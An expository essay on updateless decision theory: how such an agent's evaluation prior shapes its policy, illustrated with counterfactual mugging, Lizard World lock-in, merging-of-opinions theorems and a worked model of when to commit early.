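# Which prior an updateless agent should commit to, and how early

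## What does it mean to choose a policy from a prior?

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. On the standard account, the agent revises its beliefs as evidence comes in and always takes the action that looks best by its current beliefs. An updateless agent instead works out a complete plan from one fixed set of beliefs and keeps to that plan, even after learning things those beliefs left open. Wei Dai proposed this idea, called updateless decision theory, in a 2009 post to an online forum as a way to deal with paradoxes in existing theories. The proposal does not settle what the agent's starting beliefs should be.

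A prior is the probability assignment that an agent holds before it takes some body of evidence into account. Conditioning is the standard way to take that evidence into account. The agent discards every possibility that the evidence excludes and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one, so that P(w | e) = P(w and e) / P(e). For example, someone who gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6, and then learns that the number thrown is even, ends up giving 2, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/3 each. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. In the examples below, dollars stand in for utility. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, such as "Take an umbrella if the forecast is rain, otherwise leave it." With two possible forecasts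 and two possible actions, there are four policies, including taking the umbrella only when the forecast is dry.

### Counterfactual mugging

Choosing actions one at a time and choosing a policy in advance usually come to the same thing. The best-known case where they come apart is from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor called Omega, which never lies and can work out what an agent would do in situations that never arise, tosses a fair coin. After tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. After heads, it pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. (Nesov's own reward was $10,000. The smaller sum makes for easier arithmetic.)

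The only part of the agent's policy that matters here is what it does when asked for the money. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, an updating agent, meaning one that chooses each action by its current beliefs, gives heads a probability of zero. The $1,000 no longer counts in its calculation, so it refuses, because paying would only lose it $100. Omega can foresee that refusal, so the same agent would have received nothing after heads.

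The case is puzzling only because it has cross-branch stakes, which are payoffs in one possible world that depend on what the agent would do in another.

Nesov specified that the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed and will never meet Omega again. An agent that knew about the game beforehand could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused to pay, and then even an updating agent would pay, because $100 is the smaller loss. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, favours signing only until Omega has scanned the agent, because signing later can't affect the scan. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, typically still favours signing after the scan, because the agent treats its own decision as evidence of what the simulated copy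 does. Once the agent has seen tails, both theories recommend refusing.

Readers of Nesov's post disagreed about whether it is reasonable to pay. Some pointed out that the coin has already been tossed, so handing over $100 now cannot raise anyone's chance of getting anything. Others answered that if it is good to be the sort of agent that pays after tails, then such an agent should pay when tails comes up. One reader offered an everyday analogy in which a lottery firm comes to your door selling its last two tickets for $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys a ticket on your behalf, and it loses. Most people would probably feel that you owe him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers noted that the analogy is loose, because you will go on living next to the neighbour, and the example doesn't include the condition that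 he would have kept the winnings from a person who would not repay him.

### The updateless rule

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes an agent that pays. In the notation used here, the rule is:

choose the policy π that maximises Σ P(w) × U(w, π), summed over all possible worlds w

The agent scores its policies with an evaluation prior, a probability assignment over worlds that it does not revise. P(w) is the weight this prior gives to world w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent follows π. In counterfactual mugging there are two worlds, each with weight 0.5, and the sum of P(w)U(w, π) over them is 450 for paying and 0 for refusing. The agent computes this sum the same way whether or not it has seen how the coin landed, so it pays.

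Dai wrote the game as a short program in which the agent starts with a balance of $100 and the reward is Nesov's $10,000. Paying leaves the agent with nothing in one branch and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves it with $100 in both, so paying is worth $4,950 more on average, which matches Nesov's figure for the value of the deal before the toss.

In Dai's version, the weight P(w) can be read as partly measuring how much the agent cares about w, whereas most of the later debate treats the weights as beliefs. Dai began with an agent's preferences over how a set of possible programs should run, each program standing for a universe. Dai observed that if the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution and a utility function can represent those preferences. If the weights partly measure how much the agent cares,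 it is less clear what it would mean for them to be mistaken.

The rule in the original post also differed slightly from the one above, because Dai's first agent looked for the best output to the input it received instead of comparing entire policies. Dai found in 2010 that this can fail, and the LessWrong article gives a simple example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin fallen the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent gives probability q to its counterpart choosing $10, then choosing $10 is worth 10q and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − q). For any q above two thirds, the agent therefore chooses $10, and so does its counterpart. An agent that compares all four policies sees that "always $20" is worth $20, "always $10" is worth $10, and the two policies whose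 choice depends on the coin are worth nothing.

McAllister (2011) formalized the corrected version in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent scores each mapping f from inputs to outputs by the sum of M(f, E) × U(E) over all E, where E is a possible course of events and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. It does this once, before looking at any input. When an input X arrives, it gives the output that the highest-scoring mapping assigns to X. The formula with P(w) is the special case in which the policy and the world together determine what happens, so M(f, E) is the total weight of the worlds in which f leads to E.

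Both halves of the rule are necessary. An agent could compare whole policies and still refuse Omega if it first conditioned on having seen tails, because every policy that includes paying would then score −$100. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes the general point that, to act as it would have wished to precommit, an agent has to select a decision rule rather than a single decision and also stop conditioning on its observations. The paper therefore calls this "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection".

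*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that updateless agents outperform updating agents whenever the two disagree, because an updateless agent can always choose to act as an updating agent would, while the reverse is not always possible. The argument is sound, but performance here means expected utility under the prior. An updateless agent that sees tails ends up $100 poorer than an updating agent would, and if the prior was badly wrong about the coin, the expected gain of $450 was a poor estimate of the deal's value.

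### Updateless agents still use information

An updateless agent can still use what it observes, and it has no reason to avoid finding things out, though the name may suggest otherwise. A policy is a rule for responding to observations, so the best policy may depend heavily on them. In the discussion of Nesov's post, one reader took "updateless" to mean that an agent's conduct is set now and never varies. Another replied that the agent can act differently in different circumstances; in each, it does what its earlier self would have committed it to do.

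Dai's post gives the example of an urn holding five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, earning a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders is to state the share of red balls among those left. If the first three balls are red, red and white, the agent's first four answers are 5/10, 4/9, 3/8 and 3/7, the same answers a Bayesian would get by updating after each draw. The agent, however, is following a fixed rule whose outputs depend on the draws. It selected that rule for having the best average score as judged before any ball was drawn, and it never conditioned on what it saw.

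An updateless agent and an updating agent with the same prior choose alike whenever there are no cross-branch stakes. The total score of a policy then splits into separate parts, one for each observation, and the updateless agent maximises the total by maximising each part. Conditioning on an observation doesn't change the relative weights of the worlds compatible with it, so the updating agent makes the same choice.

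An updateless agent loses nothing by learning how Omega's coin fell, because its policy already covers each outcome. An updating agent can lose from learning the result, since it would have committed to the deal before the toss but will not honour it afterwards.

### What the rule leaves open

The $450 figure, 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100, depends on the stipulation that the coin is fair. If p is the prior probability of heads, the policy of paying is worth 1,000p − 100(1 − p), which is positive if and only if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. An updateless agent whose prior gives heads an even chance pays. One whose prior gives heads a 5 per cent chance values the same policy at $50 − $95 = −$45 and refuses, even though it follows the same rule and has seen the same coin land tails.

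The choice of prior is a technicality when everyone agrees that the coin is fair. A July 2009 forum post, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, describes a case where it matters. The post replaces the coin with an urn that holds either a red or a blue marble, and makes the reward equal to the payment, so that the break-even chance is exactly one half. Suppose the agent has studied the urn for years, its estimate has wandered up and down, and other people have been running a prediction market on the marble's colour without its knowledge. Omega appears, announces that the marble is blue, and asks for payment. The agent can't use the announcement, or it will refuse like any updating agent. But it could use yesterday's estimate, the estimate it had before it began studying the urn, or the market price. The choice affects what it does, because it should pay if the chance of red is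 0.6 and refuse if it is 0.4. The post ends with the question of which information belongs in the calculation, which the updateless rule does not specify.

The prior also has to cover what sort of predictors exist. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor that pays $1,000 to exactly those agents who would refuse to pay Omega. If q is the prior chance of meeting this predictor instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth 450(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth 1,000q, so paying is better only when q is below 9/29, about 31 per cent. Other readers objected that this is irrelevant because the agent knows it has met Omega. But then the agent is allowed to update on the meeting and not on the coin. That may be the right place to draw the line, but it is still a choice of prior and needs a defence.

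### Logical uncertainty

So far the unknowns have been facts about the world, such as how a coin fell. An agent can also be uncertain about things it could in principle work out. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines this logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. For example, the definition of pi determines whether its trillionth digit is even or odd, but a person who has never computed or looked up the digit doesn't know which. Omega could use this digit instead of a coin, asking for $100 if it is odd and paying out if it is even.

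Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this state of mind, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. A true statement about a digit of pi follows from basic arithmetic. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant et al., 2017) observes that a perfect Bayesian must therefore be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, which rules out even odds.

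A logical inductor is an algorithm designed to fill the gap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares it to a stock market. On each day n, the algorithm gives every arithmetical sentence a price that serves as its probability, while a slower process of deduction proves theorems. *Logical Induction* (2016), the paper that introduced the algorithm, shows that if the late digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 per cent for large n. Half of the ten digits are even, so the natural price for "the nth digit is even" is about one half until the digit is computed.

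Whoever chooses an updateless agent's prior has to decide which observations and how much calculation it may reflect. Dai left the second decision to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem.

### The candidates

Writers on the subject have proposed, or at least taken seriously, quite different probability assignments for the role of evaluation prior:

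- A universal prior gives weight to every computable hypothesis according to the length of the programs that produce it, with shorter programs counting for more.
- The agent's beliefs at its creation are those it had, or its maker had, when it began to run; in the discussion of his 2009 post Dai considered an agent that looks up what its creator would have written for each input, given unlimited time.
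- An ur-prior, a notion from formal epistemology, is a hypothetical credence function that reflects no evidence at all and from which rational beliefs follow by conditioning on everything one knows.
- A logically ignorant prior leaves open mathematical facts that the agent could compute or has already computed, such as the parity of that digit of pi.
- A prior formed after some learning lets the agent gather evidence and think for a while before it fixes its standpoint, at the risk of learning the result of a bet it would have wanted to accept.
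- For an AI system, the prior might express the beliefs of the people it serves, whatever the system itself would have started from.

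## Why does evidence not correct an updateless agent's prior?

For an updating agent, the choice between these candidates would matter less, because evidence tends to correct a poor prior. Suppose Ann and Bob watch someone toss a coin that is either fair or two-headed. Ann trusts the person tossing it and gives odds of 1:1000 that the coin is two-headed. Bob is suspicious and gives odds of 1000:1. A head is twice as likely from a two-headed coin as from a fair one, so each head doubles the odds for both of them. After 30 heads in a row, their odds have grown by a factor of 2^30, or about 10^9. Ann is now at about 10^6:1 and Bob at about 10^12:1, so both are almost certain that the coin is two-headed.

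This convergence is called the washout of priors. Bob's odds are still a million times Ann's, and no amount of shared evidence will change that ratio. But their probabilities are now almost equal, and the remaining difference affects only very lopsided bets. Suppose someone offers each of them a bet that wins $1 if the coin is two-headed and loses $10 million if it is fair. Ann thinks there is about a one-in-a-million chance that the coin is fair, so her expected payment is about $9.30 and she declines. Bob's expected payment is about a thousandth of a cent, so he accepts. After ten more heads, Ann's expected payment is below one cent, and she accepts too.

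### The merging theorems

In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins proved the best-known general result on when shared evidence brings people with different priors into agreement. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it for two people with priors P and Q who see the same growing stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question at issue. The distance between the two people is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. If every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P, a condition called absolute continuity, then this distance shrinks to zero with probability one under P. For both people to expect agreement, the condition must hold in both directions, so P and Q must give probability zero to the same events.

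Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved a convergence theorem for the sentences of a formal language that contains arithmetic and some terms for empirical facts. The evidence must be separating, meaning that for any two different worlds it includes a sentence that is true in one and false in the other. As such evidence accumulates, the probability of every true sentence tends to one and that of every false sentence tends to zero. If two priors also agree on what is impossible, their probabilities for all sentences converge. Both results hold "almost everywhere", meaning in a set of worlds to which the priors give probability one.

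Ann and Bob satisfy these conditions. Someone who gave the two-headed coin a probability of zero would not. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so that person would still call the coin fair after a thousand heads. Gaifman and Snir describe such a prior as dogmatic. Nielsen and Stewart point out that even a rational person cannot always avoid dogmatism, because when there are enough possibilities, as with a quantity that can take any value on a continuous scale, every prior has to give some of them probability zero. They conclude that rationality does not require absolute continuity and that the theorem assumes a good deal of agreement from the start.

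The theorems also don't establish how quickly opinions merge. In a simulation from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions*, one agent initially expects a coin to land heads about 11 per cent of the time and the other about 89 per cent. The simulation draws coins from the first agent's prior. The average distance between the agents' beliefs about all future events, on a scale from zero to one, is still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000, although their forecasts for the next toss differ by less than two percentage points by the 500th. Shared evidence can even increase disagreement in the short run. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two people give some event probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both consider a certain coin fair and unrelated to it. Both therefore give probability one half to the claim that the event and heads will either both happen or both fail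 to happen. If the coin lands heads, their probabilities for that claim become 0.1 and 0.9.

Finally, the guarantee is relative to each person's own prior, which makes them certain they will reach the truth. Gaifman and Snir therefore call their theorems an "inner justification" that does not justify any particular prior. Still, these limits are fairly mild, because an updating agent that keeps an open mind and gets informative evidence can usually recover from rather bad initial beliefs.

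### When an updateless agent learns in the same way

An updateless agent never revises its evaluation prior, but in many situations it responds to evidence exactly as Ann does. Suppose it shares her starting odds and must decide, before the first toss, whether its policy will be to accept the $10 million bet after 30 heads. The two-headed coin has a prior weight of about 0.001 and is sure to produce 30 heads. The fair coin has a weight of about 0.999 but produces them only once in 2^30 attempts, which leaves a weight of about 9.3 × 10^-10 for worlds in which a fair coin does so. Accepting the bet therefore changes the policy's score by

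0.001 × $1 − 9.3 × 10^-10 × $10,000,000 ≈ −$0.0083

The agent declines the bet. Dividing this figure by 0.001, roughly the prior probability of seeing 30 heads, gives −$8.30. Ann gets the same answer by conditioning first and then calculating. After 40 heads the sum is positive, and the updateless agent accepts the bet, as Ann does.

The same holds whenever there are no cross-branch stakes. If o stands for what the agent observes before it acts, the score of a policy π is then

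Σ over o of [ Σ over worlds w in which the agent observes o of P(w) × U(w, π(o)) ]

Each inner sum involves only the policy's instruction for one observation, and a world in which that observation is very unlikely contributes almost nothing to the sum. This is how the prior stops affecting what the agent does, even though the prior never changes. If Ann and Bob were updateless, they would still end up accepting the same bets despite starting with different weights.

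### What cross-branch stakes change

With cross-branch stakes, an instruction also affects worlds in which the agent never carries it out. Let h be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed up to some moment, and suppose that the agent can make a sacrifice at that point which costs it c. Let G be the gain that this instruction brings in worlds where h never happens, with each world weighted by its prior probability. The updateless agent makes the sacrifice if

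G > P(h) × c

An updating agent that has seen h no longer counts G, only the cost c. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent compares a G of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 with a P(h) × c of 0.5 × $100 = $50, whether or not it has seen tails.

How much an updateless agent can learn from evidence depends on which of its possible responses affect its payoffs in other possible worlds. Suppose the agent gives even odds to Omega's coin being fair or having tails on both sides, and gets to inspect the coin after the toss. On tails, Omega asks for $100. On heads, Omega pays $1,000 to agents that would have paid after seeing a fair coin land tails. The best policy is to pay if the coin is fair and refuse if it has two tails, because nothing in the heads world depends on what the agent would do with a two-tailed coin. The agent can therefore act on what it learned about the coin. Now suppose that Omega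 rewards only agents that would pay in both cases. Heads has a prior probability of one quarter, so always paying is worth 0.25 × $1,000 − 0.75 × $100 = $175, and every other policy is worth nothing or less. The agent therefore pays $100 even when it sees that the coin has two tails and could not have landed heads.

Abram Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) describes a version of the game that repeats indefinitely. Omega comes back every week, explains that it is still using the original coin toss, and asks for another $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought a reward every week instead. An agent that values money linearly faces the same calculation each time, so if it is updateless and pays once, it pays every week. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many readers would feel foolish for giving up so much for the sake of a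 world that never existed.

In that game the prior was at least correct, since the coin really was fair. The more serious worry is lock-in, where the prior contains a mistake and later evidence does not revise it. Another forum essay, *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, argues that for agents that update, reasonable priors should eventually agree in practice, but that updatelessness "throws that argument out the window". An agent that honours every commitment it would have made at some early moment also keeps the errors it would have made then.

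### Lizard World

Demski illustrates such an error with Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake. They richly reward any agent that follows the same policy as an updating agent, setting aside how it responds to this incentive. Demski gives Lizard World a prior probability of 50 per cent, but a much lower probability would have the same effect.

Suppose that the evaluation prior gives Lizard World a weight of 0.001 and Earth the remaining 0.999. The lizards pay $1 million to an agent whose policy on Earth involves a sacrifice of $100. The policy of making the sacrifice is then worth

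0.001 × $1,000,000 − 0.999 × $100 = $1,000 − $99.90 = $900.10

so the agent makes it. Suppose it then makes 30 observations, each twice as likely on Earth as in Lizard World. An updating agent with the same prior would now put the probability of Lizard World at about 10^-12. An expected reward of a millionth of a dollar would not persuade it to give up $100, even if it thought that its present act could still earn the reward. The updateless agent may understand the evidence equally well. If asked to bet on whether it is in Lizard World, with no other branch affected, it would bet at the same odds as the updating agent. It still gives up the $100, because the reward depends on its policy and the $900.10 was calculated from the prior.

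The break-even weight for Lizard World is about one in 10,000. An updateless agent that starts at one in 1,000 makes the sacrifice, and one that starts at one in 20,000 does not. They will keep behaving differently however much evidence they share. Ann and Bob began much further apart, but 40 tosses brought them to the same decision.

The lizards can also stop an updateless agent from paying Omega, which is the behaviour people wanted from such agents. Refusing to pay is what an updating agent would do, and by the earlier calculation it forgoes an expected $450. If the prior gives a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 million reward for refusing, the agent gives up 0.999 × $450, or about $450, for an expected gain of $1,000, so it refuses. Demski concludes that the usual claim that updateless agents pay in counterfactual mugging has an unstated condition, that nothing else in the prior bears on the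 choice. That is a large assumption for an agent that has to find out what sort of world it lives in, because it needs a broad prior, and broad priors (universal priors among them) give some weight to many strange worlds.

Other lizards might reward the opposite behaviour, but the strange worlds would have to cancel out rather precisely to remove the incentive for the sacrifice. If the opposite lizards offered the same reward and had a weight of 0.0008, the net gain from the sacrifice would still be $200, twice what it costs.

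Updating agents have a related problem. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one reader imagined a Bayesian who gives a high prior probability to a God who never intervenes in the world but rewards people after death for not eating apples. This person might never eat an apple. Demski agreed that the point was important but thought updateless agents have it significantly worse, since they face both this problem and Lizard World. Nothing the apple-avoider sees before death counts against the hypothesis, so the evidence is not separating in Gaifman and Snir's sense, and their theorem gives no reason to expect the belief to change. In Lizard World, by contrast, the evidence would sway any updating agent, but the updateless agent makes the sacrifice anyway.

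Another commenter on the essay compared the difficulty to traps, which are actions an agent can never reverse. An agent that avoids every action its prior marks as a possible trap will never find out which ones were safe. The agent that pays the lizards differs because it has already looked at the evidence.

### When the reward depends on one long history

So far, the agent has made the sacrifice on Earth whatever it observes there. It can also make the sacrifice in only a single history, and then a much smaller prior weight is enough.

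Suppose the agent's evaluation prior assigns Lizard World a probability of only 10^-12, about what the updating agent believed after its 30 observations. On Earth, the agent watches a fair coin being tossed. The lizards have chosen one sequence of n results, and they pay $1 million to any agent that would give up a certain sum on Earth after seeing that sequence. The expected reward is 10^-12 × $1,000,000, or a millionth of a dollar, however long the sequence is. The expected cost is the sum multiplied by the prior probability of the sequence, which halves with each additional toss.

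| Length of the sequence | Its prior probability | Expected cost of giving up $100 | Most the agent would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tosses | about 10^-3 | $0.098 | $0.001 |
| 20 tosses | about 10^-6 | $0.000095 | $1.05 |
| 30 tosses | about 10^-9 | $0.000000093 | $1,074 |
| 40 tosses | about 10^-12 | $0.000000000091 | $1.1 million |

The agent will not give up $100 after a sequence of 26 tosses, but it will after one of 27. By 40 tosses it would hand over more than the lizards would ever have paid. The amount grows because G stays fixed in the inequality above while P(h) shrinks. This is sensible from the standpoint of the prior, because the agent will almost certainly never see the chosen sequence or have to pay, but an agent that does see it pays in full. Ten more heads removed the influence of Ann's bad prior, whereas ten more tosses here make the agent willing to sacrifice about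 a thousand times as much.

Any agent's history, described in enough detail, had a minute prior probability. But the example also requires lizards who care about this one sequence, which limits how often the problem can arise. If the prior spread Lizard World's weight evenly over lizards interested in each of the 2^n possible sequences, the expected reward would also halve with every toss. The agent would then give up $100 only if the lizards together had a weight of more than about one in 10,000, as in the simple version. Evidence makes the problem worse only when the prior gives a history much more weight as something to reward than as something that will happen. A prior that gave substantial weight to an old prophecy might do this, since that weight would not depend on how likely the foretold events were.

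### Does the agent have a good reason?

An imaginary critic in Demski's essay sees nothing wrong with this. The critic argues that an updateless agent gives up the best action in its present situation only when payoffs in other branches give it good reason to, and that requiring it to learn would mean requiring it to eventually ignore those reasons. The critic adds that the agent has no better standpoint from which to judge, because its prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. The critic's case is even stronger if, as Dai proposes, the prior's weights partly measure how much the agent cares about each world. An agent that cares about the inhabitants of Lizard World to degree 0.001 has not made a factual error that evidence could expose.

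Demski grants that if one trusts the prior, being updateless is at least as good as updating in every case and better in some. But the critic has assumed that trust, and as Demski puts it, "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'." The prior in counterfactual mugging is reliable because the problem stipulates a fair coin, whereas the 0.001 for Lizard World is just what the agent happened to believe before it knew much. If a more careful judgement at the start would have given one in a billion, the policy that seemed to be worth $900.10 was really worth about −$100.

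The agent cannot tell whether its prior was sound by observing that there are no lizards, just as a single toss that lands tails does not show that a coin is unfair. The prior gave a probability of 99.9 per cent to the agent finding itself on Earth. The deal may have been sound, with the agent on the side that has to pay, or the prior may have given the lizards far too much weight, in which case the deal was never worth making. An updating agent does not need to distinguish these cases, because it refuses in both. An agent that wants to honour only sound deals does, but the updateless rule gives it no way to do so, since the rule evaluates every policy with the prior whose soundness is in doubt.

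The critic next argues that an agent must regard its own beliefs as the best available, because by its own calculations any others would lead to worse decisions on average. Demski answers that this holds only for beliefs the agent can write down in full. Alice can consistently think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, or that her own will be more accurate next year, without knowing what those beliefs are. The critic replies that she can treat such beliefs as information and use them once she learns them. But to plan for that, she would have to consider every form they might take, and they may be as large and complicated as all her current beliefs. Even if she managed it, her original prior would still determine how she responded to each of them, so this would not free her from the lizards.

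The critic also claims that any agent which updates has an incentive to rebuild itself as an updateless one. Demski responded that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged, a property called tiling, and suspected that an agent with a broad prior would modify itself too. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory. These results concern whether an agent would keep its way of making decisions, judged by its own beliefs. An agent that assigns Lizard World a probability of 0.001 could do so and still go on paying, so Demski also considers rules that would force an agent to take any given fact into account eventually.

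## What is gained by committing early, and what is lost?

An agent can update for a while before it fixes its evaluation prior. It could learn that it lives on Earth and not among the lizards, and only then commit. Committing means taking its current beliefs as its evaluation prior and following the best policy according to those beliefs from then on. But Omega may toss its coin before the agent commits, and an agent that has already seen tails will refuse to pay and so lose the deal.

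Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes a fundamental trade-off between the informational benefits of learning and its strategic disadvantages. An agent that knows more can usually choose better, but one that acts on everything it knows drops out of deals that would have benefited it in other branches. This conflict can arise over any fact. In Soto's example, an agent that expects to play the version of Omega's game that uses the trillionth digit of pi has a reason not to compute the digit. But the digit, or the mathematics involved in computing it, might be useful elsewhere, and by a standard theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an ordinary decision maker.

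The strategic gains also arise outside Omega's games. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* mentions the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. A player who judges each offer when it arrives will accept $1 out of $100, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. Updateless agents refuse such offers and also resist simple forms of blackmail.

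Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has a reason to stay ignorant, since it can compute the digit and still pay Omega. Soto agreed, but replied that such an agent has to decide in advance whether its later actions will depend on what it learns, and that it can decide badly. Strictly speaking, then, the strategic disadvantage applies to agents that learn something before committing to how they will use it.

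### Ten coins and a choice

In a small model of the gains and losses from committing early, Omega tosses ten fair coins, one per period, and offers the usual deal on each. Each deal is worth $450 before its coin lands.

After the tenth period, the agent must also choose between two options, A and B. The right one is worth $3,000 and the wrong one nothing. At the start the agent can only guess, so its chance of choosing wrongly is 1/2. New evidence in each period halves that chance, to 1/4 after one period, 1/8 after two and 1/2,048 after ten. The agent can commit after t periods, for any t from 0 to 10. It gets nothing from coins that landed before it committed.

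If the agent's policy may depend on later evidence, no commitment date does better than t = 0. At t = 0, the agent can commit to paying Omega whenever a coin lands tails and, after the tenth period, choosing whichever option the evidence favours. The ten deals are worth 10 × $450 = $4,500. The choice between A and B is worth $3,000 × (1 − 1/2,048), or about $2,998.50, which makes $7,498.50 in all. Waiting does not improve the choice between A and B, since the policy uses all ten periods of evidence anyway, and each period of delay loses a deal worth $450.

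Now suppose that committing also fixes the choice between A and B. The agent might have to sign a contract that names one of them, or leave its instructions with a machine that cannot read the evidence. The value of committing at date t is then

450(10 − t) + 3,000(1 − 0.5^(t+1))

| Date of commitment | Value of the remaining deals | Value of the choice if fixed at that date | Total | Total if the choice can wait |
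|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,500 | $1,500 | $6,000 | $7,498.50 |
| 1 | $4,050 | $2,250 | $6,300 | $7,048.50 |
| 2 | $3,600 | $2,625 | $6,225 | $6,598.50 |
| 3 | $3,150 | $2,812.50 | $5,962.50 | $6,148.50 |
| 10 | $0 | $2,998.50 | $2,998.50 | $2,998.50 |

The best date to commit is now t = 1. Waiting through the first period loses a deal worth $450 but adds $750 to the value of the choice. Waiting through a second period loses another $450 and adds only $375.

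The best time to commit depends on how much the right option is worth. If it were worth only $1,000, the first period of evidence would add $250 and the agent should commit at once. If it were worth $30,000, the agent should wait until t = 5. Even then, it should give up only half of Omega's deals, because its judgement improves so quickly that later evidence adds little.

With the original stakes, the agent that must fix its choice can get at most $6,300, which is $1,198.50 less than the agent that can leave the choice open can get. Both agents face the same coins and evidence. The second does better because it can commit to Omega's deals without committing to A or B.

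### Why an early commitment is never worse by the agent's own prior

The result for flexible policies does not depend on the numbers. An agent that commits now can copy whatever it would do if it committed later, just as an updateless agent can always copy an updating one. So its best policy now is at least as good, by its present beliefs, as waiting.

Demski and colleagues prove a related result about agents that can modify themselves. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, an agent that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers one that involves rewriting itself, because another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and is worth the same. The condition on payoffs is a fairness assumption, which excludes, for instance, worlds that reward agents for running on a particular kind of processor.

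An agent also doesn't need to wait for evidence about Omega's coins before committing. As with the coin that might have had two tails, whether the best policy uses such evidence depends on how Omega decides whom to reward. Demski and colleagues imagine a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, and let the agent watch some practice tosses. If the reward depends only on what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should estimate the bias and pay unless the chance of being on the paying side is above 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what it saw. An agent that commits at the start can adopt the right policy for either version.

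### Where the trade-off comes from

The argument assumes that the agent can work out and store a fully flexible policy. If the evidence about A and B consists of ten yes-or-no clues, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of clues and 2^1,024 rules for responding to them, a number with 309 digits. The agent doesn't need to compare all these rules, because "choose whichever option the evidence favours" is short and easy to find. But it can rely on that rule only because it knows in advance what it will choose between and what sort of evidence will matter.

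Soto points out that if the parity of a digit of pi could only be useful for answering a quiz-show host, one could commit to computing it for that question and forgetting it right after. In practice, people don't know which situations they will face, which facts will help in them, or even which facts there are to learn. Demski and colleagues argue that a powerful agent can't feasibly be built to choose all its responses in one computation, since a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

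Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise for agents that learn by computing. A logical inductor runs for a short time, then chooses a policy for using the results of a logical inductor that runs for longer. Demski shows that this handles several problems that seem to require an updateless agent, but doubts that it offers the insight a real solution would. The paper also leaves open how long the first inductor should run, and therefore how early the agent should commit. If the inductor stops too soon, it may choose a poor policy, but if it runs for too long, it may already have computed the digit that Omega was going to use.

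The argument also depends on the agent's prior being accurate. Under that prior, committing to all ten of Omega's deals carries almost no risk, because the agent loses money overall only if every coin lands tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. But playing many times protects the agent only against bad luck, not a wrong prior. If all ten coins have tails on both sides, the agent pays $1,000 and could never have received anything.

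Suppose that the agent is certain the coins are fair, whereas a more careful judgement would have put a 40 per cent chance on their all being two-tailed. Suppose also that the agent will get to inspect the coins after the first period. Leaving A and B aside, the values by the more careful judgement are:

- Committing at the start to pay every time is worth 0.6 × $4,500 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $2,300.
- Waiting one period, and committing only if the coins prove to be fair, is worth 0.6 × $4,050 = $2,430.
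- Committing at the start to pay for the first coin, and for the rest only if they prove to be fair, is worth $230 + $2,430 = $2,660.

Waiting is better than committing to pay every time, but the flexible policy is better than both, so an agent that took the 40 per cent chance into account would have no reason to wait. The agent in the example has left that chance out. By its own prior, an immediate commitment is worth $4,500 and a delay $4,050, so it sees no reason to wait even though waiting would help it. Waiting beats a commitment to pay every time only if the chance of the mistake is above 9/29, or about 31 per cent, because missing the first deal costs more than paying for a few bad ones would. If the mistake led to larger losses, waiting would be justified at a lower probability.

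Soto compares an agent that commits early to a gambler who always makes the bet with the highest average return. Such gamblers tend to go broke sooner than those who follow the Kelly rule, which limits how much of their wealth they stake on each bet. Updating agents might similarly last longer than agents that stake everything on their prior. But updating agents might also lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, and Soto leaves open which effect is stronger.

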